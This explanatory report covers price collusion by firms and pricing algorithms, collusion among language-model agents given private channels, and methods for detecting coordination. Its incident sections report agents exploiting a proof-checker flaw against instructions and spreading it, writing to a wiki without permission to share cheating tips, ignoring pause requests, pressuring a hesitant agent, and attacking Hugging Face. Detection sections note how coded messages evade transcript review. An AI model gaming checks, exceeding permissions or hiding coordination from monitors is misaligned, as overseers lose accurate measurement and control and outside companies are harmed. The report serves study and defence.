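Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements, so firms do not break it merely by watching and matching each other's public prices. Cases about public statements therefore tend to depend on whether the statements helped to form or carry out an agreement.

Courts have disagreed even about whether price lists help firms collude. In a 1992 case about fibreglass insulation, a US appeals court thought list prices would be an awkward tool for collusion because sellers gave customers individual discounts. The Danish figures give this view some support. The two largest concrete producers had almost identical list prices before publication began to have an effect, yet they still competed through discounts.

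Also in 1992, the US Department of Justice accused airlines of colluding through the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which distributed their fares electronically. According to the department, an airline could announce a fare increase for a future date, see whether its rivals matched it, and withdraw or change it before selling any tickets at that fare. The airlines settled, the last of them in 1994, and agreed to stop most such advance announcements, so no court ruled on whether the announcements amounted to an agreement.

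The department began investigating airlines again in 2015, this time over limits on seats, and asked them for their communications with one another, with analysts and with major shareholders. Passengers sued, citing the earnings calls. By July 2021, American and Southwest had settled the passengers' class action, while the case continued against Delta and United.

The European Commission has also treated public statements as possible evidence of collusion. In January 2024 it carried out surprise inspections at tyre manufacturers, which it suspected of coordinating prices partly through public communications. Michelin challenged the order to inspect its premises. In July 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the order for part of the period it covered and upheld the rest. An inspection is an early step in an investigation and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

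In August 2024, the Department of Justice and eight state attorneys general sued RealPage, an American company that sells rent-setting software, over private data that landlords shared through it. The software collects detailed and nearly current information on rents and occupancy from competing landlords and recommends a rent for each apartment. According to the complaint, clients could accept recommendations in bulk but had to reject them one at a time, and a rejection could lead to a discussion with a RealPage adviser. Under a settlement proposed in 2025, RealPage could no longer base its recommendations on competitors' data from the previous 12 months or on non-public market surveys.

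RealPage resembles the intermediary in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model in some ways. It knows more about demand than its clients do, and it withholds detailed data even when they ask, citing antitrust risk. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that landlords who used software like RealPage's charged much less than others during the financial crisis and slightly more in other years. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider this broadly consistent with an intermediary that passes on precise news about weak demand and vaguer news about strong demand, though they stress that the evidence is limited. Software that simply tracked the market better would also have lowered rents quickly in a slump. The model also fits less well because most apartment buildings in most local markets do not use such software.

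*Too Noisy to Collude?* (2025) proposes that regulators limit what pricing algorithms can learn by requiring them to work only with data whose precision has been deliberately reduced. This is consistent with the finding that vagueness helps a cartel, because that finding concerns what an intermediary reveals, while noisy data reduces what it knows. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, a less informed intermediary lowers the profit from collusion. One that knows demand exactly can be vague when that keeps prices high and precise otherwise. The remedy could still backfire if the algorithm mainly tracks costs, because consumers then benefit when it is more accurate. It would also do nothing about pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without sharing any data.

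## What AI agents do with and without a shared channel

Pricing programs can learn to charge high prices without exchanging messages. In 2020, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues simulated two competing sellers whose programs could see each other's past prices but had no other contact. According to *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026), the programs usually captured about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits.

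In the simulated market, a lower price attracts more customers but not all of them. If seller i charges pᵢ and its rival charges pⱼ, the share of customers who buy from seller i is

e^(μ(a − pᵢ)) / [ e^(μ(a − pᵢ)) + e^(μ(a − pⱼ)) + e^(μa₀) ]

Here a is the quality of both products, a₀ is the appeal of buying nothing, and μ measures how sensitive customers are to price. Suppose a is 2, a₀ is 0, μ is 4 and each unit costs 1 to make. If each seller sets its best price given the other's, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.22 per potential customer. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.93 and earn 0.34 on each. If both sellers charge 1.70, each earns about 0.30, which closes 70% of the gap in profit. But either seller could then earn 0.32 by cutting its price to 1.57 while its rival stayed at 1.70.

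The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning from rewards. For each recent history of prices, a program estimates the value of every price it could charge next:

value = profit now + δ · (value of the best choice next period)

where δ is the discount factor. In the earlier example, two sellers each earned 10 a month at high prices and 5 at low ones, while a seller who cut alone earned 15 and its rival 2. Suppose δ is 0.9, and the programs have learned from experience that one cut is followed by low prices from then on. A high price is then worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, while a cut is worth only 15 + 0.9 × 50 = 60. Nobody instructed either program to punish cuts, but each now expects punishment and avoids it. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, describe the 2020 experiments as evidence that programs can learn such strategies.

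### High prices as a by-product of learning

Economists disagree about whether punishment explains all such prices. This matters because Joseph Harrington, for one, uses "collusion" only for strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for deviating.

Douglas and colleagues study programs that cannot punish a rival because they receive no information about its prices or even its existence. Each program chooses between a high and a low price, records its own profit, and compares the average profit from each choice. Computer scientists call these programs bandit learners.

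Suppose both sellers use the same program, and it never makes a random choice. Both copies start in the same state, so they choose the same price, earn the same profit and match again in the next round. Each earns 10 when both charge the high price and 5 when both charge the low one. A seller would earn 15 by charging the low price while the other charged the high one, but that never happens, so both programs settle on the high price.

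What matters here is how often the two programs happen to make the same choice, which Douglas and colleagues call synchronicity. Consider the months in which one program charged the high price, and let s_H be the share of them in which its rival did too. Let s_L be the same share for the low price. The program's average profits are then

high price: 10s_H + 2(1 − s_H) = 2 + 8s_H

low price: 5s_L + 15(1 − s_L) = 15 − 10s_L

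The high price looks better if 8s_H + 10s_L is more than 13. When the programs always match, the sum is 18. When the rival's choices are unrelated to the program's own, s_H and s_L add up to 1 and the sum is at most 10, so the low price looks better. Random experiments tend to break the match, and the long-run result depends on whether they continue:

| How both programs experiment | Do they settle on high prices? |
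| --- | --- |
| At random, at a rate that never falls | Never |
| At random, but less and less often | Sometimes, depending on chance events along the way |
| Without any randomness | Always |

Firms have little reason to choose the first kind of program, because it keeps trying prices it has already found to be worse. The other two kinds eventually make the best choice in a fixed environment, which makes them more attractive to a firm that isn't trying to collude. A little randomness, for example in how a program breaks ties, may not prevent high prices. However, the model has only two prices, and a given pair of prices always produces the same profits. Hansen and colleagues (2021) found that a similar effect was sensitive to noise in profits.

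Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, describe another route to high prices. Their programs do watch each other, but they care only about current profit, so no threat of future punishment can influence them. Suppose seller i sells 12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ units and production costs nothing. The competitive price is then 4, and the price that maximises joint profit is 6. Each program uses past data to predict its rival's price from its own:

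predicted pⱼ = α₀ + α₁pᵢ

The price that maximises its profit, if this prediction is right, is

pᵢ = (12 + α₀) / (2(2 − α₁))

A program charges 4 if it expects its rival to charge 4 regardless of the program's own price (α₀ = 4, α₁ = 0). It charges 4.67 if it expects the rival to match half of any change in that price (α₀ = 2, α₁ = 0.5), and 6 if it expects an exact match (α₀ = 0, α₁ = 1).

Both prices also vary slightly at random, usually independently, but occasionally they happen to move together for a while. Each program then estimates that the other is responding to it, and raises its price. Since both prices are now rising, the new data seem to confirm the estimate, and prices climb quickly to nearly 6. The feedback stops there, the random variations become unrelated again, and prices fall back towards 4. On a chart, this could look like a cartel that broke down in a price war. The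 episodes are rare but recur, and they disappear as the number of sellers grows.

We therefore cannot tell from high prices alone which of these mechanisms produced them. Cho and Williams conclude that coordinated price rises by algorithms are not evidence of collusion without further evidence, such as inside information about the algorithm. The right remedy also depends on the cause. Brown and MacKay proposed in 2023 that regulators prohibit pricing algorithms from responding to competitors' prices. This would stop programs from punishing a rival's price cuts, but it would not affect programs that never saw those prices. Evidence from real markets does not settle which mechanism is responsible either. Assad and colleagues found that in German petrol markets with two sellers, prices rose when both adopted pricing algorithms, as we would expect under any of these explanations.

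### Learning programs that end up competing

Nisan and Zerah prove that a large class of learning programs cannot sustain high prices against each other. The definition starts from what each price would have earned in the past, given what the rival actually charged. A price a is d-dominated by another price a′ after t periods if

number of periods in which a would have earned at least as much as a′ ≤ d · t

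When d is small, this means a′ would almost always have been better. A program is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0, there is a d > 0 such that in the long run it chooses d-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of periods.

In the two-seller example, the low price would have earned more every month, either 15 instead of 10 or 5 instead of 2. A domination-avoiding program therefore almost entirely stops charging the high price. With more prices to choose from, the programs drop the higher ones in several steps. In the market described at the start of this section, suppose the highest available price is 1.93. Whatever the rival charges, 1.66 earns more than any higher price. Once both programs have dropped everything above 1.66, 1.55 earns more than any price above it, then 1.51, and so on down to about 1.47.

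The result for this market assumes that both sellers use domination-avoiding programs and have the same costs and product quality. It also assumes that they choose from a finite list of prices that extends to both sides of the competitive price, with gaps of at most ε. Under these conditions, the share of periods in which a seller's price is within 2ε of the competitive price approaches 100%. This long-run guarantee does not rule out a costly spell of high prices at the beginning.

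Many standard learning methods belong to the class, even when a program remembers recent prices and learns separately for each remembered situation. Memory alone therefore does not explain why the Q-learning programs can collude. They can collude because they count future profits, so they will give up 15 today to avoid low prices later. Nisan and Zerah regard this as the main limitation of their result, since agents clever enough to look ahead will fall outside the class. The identical bandit programs also fall outside it, but because they compare profits from different months and never learn what the other price would have earned in the same month.

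Low external regret, a more familiar condition, is too weak to rule out high prices. A program has low external regret if, in the long run, no fixed price would have earned noticeably more than the prices it chose. Nisan and Zerah construct programs that meet this condition and still reach arbitrarily high prices, in a version of the market where customers must buy from one of the two sellers.

Nisan and Zerah also report that Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found similar collusion in 2024 when commercial language models set the prices. The theorem offers little reassurance about such models, because a language model may look ahead and may know about price wars from its training text without having experienced one. Researchers have since studied language-model agents in markets where sellers can divide several products among themselves, and in double auctions, where buyers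 and sellers both submit prices.

### Giving two agents a private channel

In the laboratory experiment with human sellers described earlier, open discussion kept prices high even when price announcements did not. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how private talk affects language models in teams rather than markets. The agents in a team share one objective, and the paper defines collusion as a subgroup steering the team away from it.

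In one task, each agent represents a software engineer and privately knows what every job on a list would cost it. The agents discuss their plans over several rounds, and then each picks one job. The team scores points for the number and priority of the jobs it covers, and loses points for costs and duplicated choices. Other tasks involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments.

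In the control condition, all agents talked on one public channel. In the second condition, two agents chosen at random also had a private channel, which the researchers presented neutrally, with no hint that they should collude. In the third, the researchers told the two agents to maximise their combined reward.

Nakamura and colleagues measured actions and words separately. For actions, they used regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by choosing differently, given what the others chose. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's. For words, another language model rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. The table compares each of 19 models with its own results in the control condition.

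| | Neutral private channel | Told to favour each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the private channel helped the pair. If the channel had no effect, each model's result would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and at least 11 of 19 would rise about a third of the time. Across all models, the neutral channel increased the pair's advantage by 0.31 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could well be zero. The collusion rating rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71, so the channel reliably changed what the agents said, even though it had no reliable effect on what they did.

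Even the change in what the agents said is hard to interpret. On one of the three rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private exchange from the neutral condition, an agent claims a job that suits it and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplication, which is what the whole team would want. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel.

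GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In a larger test of 50 paired runs, the private channel raised its pairs' advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues treat this as exploratory evidence because they chose the model after seeing its pairs gain a large advantage in the first test.

In other cases, agents planned to collude in their messages but then often chose actions that did not favour the pair. The researchers call this "collusion on paper". To test whether other agents had simply taken the best jobs first, they let the colluding pair choose before everyone else, using the model Kimi-K2-Instruct. The pair still did little better, so it had failed to take good options that were available. Models whose messages looked more collusive did not gain a larger advantage.

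A coalition's success also depended on its control over the outcome. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often could not. In the scheduling task, colluding agents repeatedly claimed that one colleague was away all week. As more agents made this claim, more of the others believed it, but the quality of the final schedule changed less. When each colluder spread a false claim about a different colleague, the others often rejected the claims if they could easily check with someone nearby. Auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims before anyone relied on them both significantly reduced collusion.

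The pairs in these experiments did not have to find each other, but Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some language models can identify a willing partner during an ordinary public discussion.

### A library that spread a cheat

Agents that share a board can pool their answers, which the operator may want. They may also use the board to break rules, though an agent can do that alone. Neither pooling answers nor breaking rules is collusion in itself.

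Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical problems to work on. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their instructions forbade any attempt to get round the automatic proof checker. They had several approved ways to share their work: they could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library that received a copy of every accepted proof.

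In the first 57 minutes, the agents correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the checker and exploited it. The exploit spread through the library, and later through messages between agents. Within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the other 34 problems.

An accepted proof in the library revealed more than a technique. It also showed that the checker had let the technique through, and some agents concluded that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Honest agents were also losing out. A problem left the pool once any agent had solved it, so an agent could spend a long time on a real proof only for another to claim the problem with a false one. The DeepMind researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

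| Agents | Response to the exploit |
| --- | --- |
| 9 | Used it |
| 5 | Hesitated at first, then used it under competitive pressure |
| 24 | Refused to use it and raised objections |
| 62 | Never became aware of it |

Every agent could read the library, but most did not notice what was in it, so it was not strictly a public announcement.

Some agents objected publicly. One told everyone on the board that the remaining solutions were fake and called the exercise a sham. Another stopped work until the organisers restored integrity, and a third demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. None of this stopped the exploit. Nobody was monitoring the agents' reports during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

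Pooling answers was part of the design, but the 14 agents who used the exploit clearly broke a rule. Most of their behavior looks more like imitation than collusion. They were competing for the same problems, and five of them gave in and used the exploit because they were losing. Agents who passed the exploit on in messages came closer to collusion, since they helped others cheat. This was one run with one model, so another group might divide very differently.

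### The wiki incident

In 2026, OpenAI's agents set up shared boards that nobody had approved. One was on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found the posts and published a report in early September. SiliconANGLE reports about 17,000 posts, while Clark quotes 18,000.

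A timeline by the software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts to 24 May. A human moderator noticed them on 2 June and began to clean up. Activity jumped on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week, and fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a brief return at the start of July.

According to Clark's account of the report, the agents' task involved looking up information on the web. They were supposed to be able to read web pages but not write to them. They used the wiki to ask for answers, combine results and share ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) describes the posts as tips on how to cheat in tasks OpenAI was using to assess the agents.

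Pooling answers broke the rules, because the agents had no permission to write to the site. The exchange also fits the definition of collusion fairly well. Agents who received answers could do better on their tasks, while OpenAI got a less accurate picture of what each agent could do alone. It is less clear that the agents were pursuing a common goal, since each could have used the board just to finish its own task.

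OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, an AI system's failure to follow human intentions. In its statement, which appears in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said its agents had written to several internet sites. It added that there was no clear standard for reporting such incidents and that it was working on one.

### The Hugging Face incident

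The second board played a part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour back to training runs in May. In many of these runs, agents were supposed to work alone but found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal service. In one of the first messages, on 12 May, an agent asked whether anyone had found a missing file.

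OpenAI says such communication often began when an agent left a note or file for its own later use. Another agent would notice it, realize the first agent was there, and work out that the same place could carry messages. OpenAI suspects that agents picked up the habit of communicating from training on other tasks, where they were allowed to work together.

In July, OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills on 898 difficult tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of them, and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes what the agents did on the board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages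 and files, and roughly 700 had taken part in the attack.

At first, most messages were questions and requests for help. Some agents worked together without authorisation, but on the intended solutions to their tasks, including teams whose members all had the same task. Soon most messages were about ways to cheat, and dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks were looking for a method that would work for all of them.

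One agent became an important coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the group. This is stronger evidence of collusion than anything known about the wiki, because an agent pursuing only its own task would have avoided the risk. But some of these agents already believed they had spoiled their own chances of success, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

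The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Many already had the answer the test required, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found it. They took this belief from a published paper and code and spread it on the board, which kept hundreds of agents working to pass the supposed check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so this extra work did not improve their scores.

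Some agents ignored requests to pause and interfered with others' work, while others took on goals from the board despite doubts. One agent reasoned that it should not harm a real company's systems, and stopped. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents' safety properties often do not carry over to groups. This exchange suggests one way that can happen, since a message from one agent can pressure another that would otherwise have held back.

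All three terms apply to this incident. The agents pooled what they knew, broke rules by communicating and by attacking another company, and coordinated to defeat a test that OpenAI relied on, even though they gained nothing from coordinating.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. METR had independent access. Its three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

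An OpenAI team noticed messages on the board in late May, but the people who handled an outage of the service in early July did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. They accidentally erased the messages when they rebuilt the service, and the agents had a new board running by 8 July. OpenAI discovered the wider activity only after a security alert on 19 July, six days after the end of the period in which METR counted the 70,000 messages and files.

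## Detecting coordination from what agents say and do

An overseer who watches agents closely can still misread what they do, because agents often behave alike for innocent reasons. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose a high or a low price in every round. Each chooses high half the time, and their prices match in 90% of rounds. The mutual information between their choices is

I = 0.9 · log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 · log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

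If they chose independently it would be zero, so 0.53 bits may look like good evidence that they are coordinating.

But suppose there is a public forecast of demand, which is equally likely to be high or low. Ann and Bob have no contact. Each follows the forecast with probability q and otherwise does the opposite. Their prices match when both follow it or both depart from it, so a 90% match requires

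q² + (1 − q)² = 0.9, which gives q ≈ 0.947

The mutual information is again 0.53 bits. We can tell the two cases apart by calculating it separately for rounds with a high forecast and rounds with a low one. If Ann and Bob were only following the forecast, it falls to zero, because once we know the forecast, knowing Ann's price doesn't help us predict Bob's. If they were coordinating privately and ignoring the forecast, it stays at 0.53.

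This check can flag innocent agents and miss colluding ones. If Ann and Bob both buy a weather report that the overseer doesn't know about, their prices will stay correlated even though they are innocent. If they have agreed to use the public forecast as their cue, the check removes the evidence against them. The two contractors who took turns according to a public coin toss would pass for the same reason. Two sellers who always charge the high price would also pass, because prices that never vary have zero mutual information.

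### Information-theoretic tests

In *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022) found that mutual information between players' actions was a good indicator of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, even when the players colluded only partially. They also extended the method to poker. Rock-paper-scissors suits this test unusually well because honest players have no public forecast to follow and do best by choosing at random. In a market, honest sellers respond to the same demand and costs, so an overseer has to account for these before treating mutual information as evidence of collusion.

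An overseer also has to estimate mutual information from a limited record, and chance matches push the estimate up. If two independent agents each choose among k options for n rounds, the usual estimate is too high by about

(k − 1)² / (2n · ln 2) bits

For 20 prices and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.26 bits, half the figure in the example above, even though the agents act independently. Sorting the rounds by level of demand makes the problem worse because each level then has fewer rounds.

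A permutation test checks whether chance matches could explain the measured mutual information. The overseer repeatedly shuffles Bob's prices among rounds with the same demand and recalculates the mutual information each time. If the real figure is higher than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test assumes that rounds with the same demand are interchangeable. If both sellers change their prices slowly, shuffling destroys patterns that honest sellers would also produce, and the test can raise a false alarm.

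*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* proposes measuring who benefits instead. Its "collusion table", tested on poker, records how much players' actions benefit one another. The method doesn't assume any particular pattern of play and can catch partners whose moves look unrelated. It resembles the coalition advantage that Nakamura and colleagues calculated for teams of language models.

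### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Most detectors give each case a score, and the overseer investigates cases above some threshold. Recall is the share of cases with real coordination that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both.

When collusion is rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 groups of agents collude, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the innocent groups. It flags 90 colluding groups and 999 innocent ones, so only about 8% of the flagged groups are colluding.

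AUROC summarises a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random guilty case scores higher than a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful detector. If 5% of innocent cases score above every guilty case and the other 95% score below, the AUROC is 0.95. But an overseer who can tolerate only 1% false alarms has to set the threshold above all the guilty cases, so recall is zero.

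The figures also depend on when the detector gives its score. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) simulated committees of three to eight language-model agents. The agents discussed a case for four rounds, then voted between the option that the evidence supported and a target that the colluders were told to promote. A rule that only checked for votes for the target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. An overseer who wants to stop a bad decision needs a score before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman also count every attempt at collusion, even when some colluders did not vote for the target.

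Mohsin and Rahman's study mainly concerns activation probes, but they also measured how much an overseer could learn from the public discussion. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The best detector they could build from the agents' public positions caught 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reading transcripts cannot be a complete safeguard, because agents who share something private can coordinate through messages that look ordinary to everyone else.

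### Regret audits

We can also check whether each seller's prices made sense given what its rivals did. In the earlier example, a seller earned 10 a month when both sellers kept their prices high, but would have earned 15 by cutting its own. Its regret, the extra profit it could have earned, is 5 a month. If both charge the low price, each earns 5 and would have earned only 2 by charging more, so neither has any regret. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that regulators require pricing programs to have demonstrably low regret.

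They use a demanding measure called calibrated regret. We sort the rounds by the price the seller charged, and for each price we find the replacement that would have earned the most in those rounds:

R = Σₚ max over q of (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) · [ (q − c) · xₜ(q) − (p − c) · xₜ(p) ]

Here πₜ(p) is the probability that the program chose price p in round t, xₜ(p) is the number of units it would have sold at that price given its rivals' actual prices, c is its cost per unit, and T is the number of rounds.

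External regret, which compares a seller's results with those of a single fixed price, is too lenient. Hartline and colleagues show this with an example of two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The second seller always charges 0.66. The first can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66 to avoid competing with the second seller.

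| First seller's prices | Average profit per buyer |
| --- | --- |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for others | 0.178 |
| Best single price for everyone (0.52) | 0.177 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for others | 0.191 |

The seller earns slightly more than it would have by always charging any single price, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

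A seller doesn't incur calibrated regret merely because its prices move with a rival's. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher on weekdays, so each does best by charging more on those days. If all sellers have almost no calibrated regret, their prices are close to a correlated equilibrium, so they cannot all pass the test while keeping prices above the level such an equilibrium allows. However, the two contractors with the coin were also in a correlated equilibrium, so both would have zero regret even though their customer received only one bid a week.

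#### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs each price the seller charged, the amount it sold, and the probabilities with which its program chose among prices, but not the program's code or any data from rivals. Nobody observes what the seller would have sold at other prices, but the auditor can estimate this if the program sometimes experiments. Suppose the seller charges a particular price in a random 5% of rounds and sells 0.4 units each time. The auditor records 0.4/0.05 = 8 for those rounds and 0 for the rest, which averages to the correct 0.4.

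The original method required the program to give every price some chance of being chosen in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, relax this rule by assuming the worst about prices the program never tries. Sales cannot rise when the price does, so the auditor assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the program did try, or to every buyer if there is no such price. A seller that never varies its price will usually fail the audit, even if that price is competitive, because it has no evidence that a lower price would have earned less.

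The auditor then calculates regret for every cost the seller might plausibly have, takes the lowest result, and adds a margin of error. The seller passes if the total is at most twice the target level of regret, r. With k possible prices, a highest price of P, a probability of at least π for every price the program uses, and a permitted error rate of α, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable verdict is

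T = 2 · ln(2k²/α) · (kP/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

For ten prices of up to 1, a π of 0.05, an r of 0.05 and an error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 290 million rounds. This is a worst-case figure, but the audit is still much better suited to online markets with very frequent sales than to markets like cement.

#### Sellers that pass by appearing to have higher costs

Uncertainty about costs is a more basic weakness. In each of 100 simulations, two Q-learning programs with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 competed for a million rounds. They usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, while the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3, because a seller with higher costs would have good reason to charge more. If the regulator set the limit at 0.006 and considered a cost of 0.3 plausible,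 the seller would pass.

That comparison uses the estimated regret without the margin of error. The program experimented in only 1% of rounds, and if it spread its experiments evenly over all 19 prices, the formal margin after a million rounds would be about 150. Since a seller always earns less than 1 per round, every seller using this program would fail the audit. A practical audit would need a much tighter margin and better information about costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and having outside suppliers of pricing programs record the costs sellers enter.

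Sellers also fail the audit if their programs are bad at maximising profit. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good programs are widely available. But the audit's result doesn't depend on how the high prices came about. The identical bandit programs that drifted to high prices would have high regret, as would programs that had learned to punish price cuts.

### Screens for bids and prices

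Regulators can also look for suspicious patterns in market data before they investigate any particular firm. Hartline and colleagues describe a screen for procurement auctions that Sylvain Chassang, Kei Kawai and colleagues published in 2022 and applied to real bids. It likewise checks whether a firm could have earned more by bidding differently. The investigators have everyone's bids, and the auction's rules determine who wins, so they can work out what a different bid would have won without experiments. The screen allows a firm's costs to change between auctions, but it tests only alternatives in which the firm raises or lowers all its bids by the same percentage.

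For example, suppose a firm with a cost of 90 keeps winning contracts with bids of 100, and the next-lowest bid is always at least 105. If it had raised every bid by 4%, to 104, it would have won the same contracts and earned 14 on each instead of 10. An honest firm could miss this once or twice, because it doesn't know its rivals' bids in advance, but over hundreds of auctions we would expect it to notice. A cartel could produce the same pattern if the other members bid high to let a chosen firm win.

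Ordinary prices provide less evidence for a screen. We might look for sellers whose prices suddenly become very similar, as concrete prices did in Aarhus. But prices would also become more similar if buyers could compare them more easily, and the Danish case was suspicious because prices rose while costs were flat or falling. Rising prices are ambiguous too, since Cho and Williams's programs produced what looked like a cartel and its collapse when there was no cartel. Such a screen can help a regulator decide where to investigate, but the regulator needs other evidence to establish what happened.

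### Testing agents with specially designed choices

An overseer who controls the environment can run experiments instead of waiting for evidence. *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024) shows how a platform could find hidden coalitions by offering agents choices that would attract them only if they were partners.

Suppose the platform lets Bob pay 1 so that Ann receives 2. If they share their earnings, they gain 1 together, so he should pay. If they don't, he has no reason to.

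Testing every pair separately would be slow, so the platform numbers the agents and tests them all at once. In the first round, each agent can make such a payment to any agent with a lower number. An agent that pays must have a partner among those lower-numbered agents. The platform then offers that agent only half of the list, sees whether it still pays, and keeps halving until one partner remains. Once every agent has finished, the platform can join the pairs into complete coalitions.

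With n agents this takes about log₂(n) + 2 rounds, or 12 for 1,000 agents. An earlier method, which revealed only whether anyone at all wanted to deviate, needed on the order of n · log n rounds. If the platform can only run auctions, it needs

(1 + log₂ n) · (1 + c) + 1

rounds, where c is the size of the largest coalition. For 1,000 agents in coalitions of at most three, that is about 45.

These results are theoretical and assume that partners share their earnings and always choose what is best for them jointly. Two sellers who tacitly keep prices high but don't share profits would never make the payment, so this test would miss them. It could also wrongly flag a generous agent as a colluder, or miss partners who recognise the test and prefer to give up a small gain.

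### Removing or changing the channel

If we suspect that two agents are coordinating through messages, we can change or remove the messages and see whether the agents act differently. Nakamura and colleagues instead added a private channel between two agents and compared the results with public discussion alone. But an agent may respond to a missing message only because it has never encountered a blank before. Even if changing what a message says changes how the agents act, the message may have been an ordinary public statement that any listener would have acted on.

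*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* addresses both problems with a test that starts from logs of the inputs a suspected partner received. Another model rewords the speaker's message without changing its meaning, and the tester gives both versions to a fresh copy of the partner. The tester repeats this with an outsider, a copy of the same model that has the same public information but not the partner's private instructions and notes. If the rewording changes the partner's response but not the outsider's, the original wording probably has a private meaning for the partner.

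To measure the reaction, the tester sorts the replies into four actions (lowering a price, holding it, raising it or withdrawing the offer) and calculates

½ · Σ |share of replies with the original wording − share with the new wording|

with the sum running over the four actions. If a partner holds its price 90% of the time and lowers it 10% of the time with the original wording, and the shares become 30% and 70% with the new one, the result is 0.6. Replies vary by chance even when the message stays the same, so the tester subtracts the difference expected from chance alone. The final score is the partner's result minus the outsider's.

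The experiment used simulated markets with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the model DeepSeek v4-flash. Each seller could send the others one message an hour for ten hours. In some markets, two sellers shared a private code, which one used in the wording of its messages to tell the other whether to hold or lower its price. There were ten markets of each type. For comparison, a separate model read all the sellers' messages and judged whether each market contained collusion.

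| Type of market | Partner's score minus outsider's (95% interval) | Markets the message reader flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody told to collude | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
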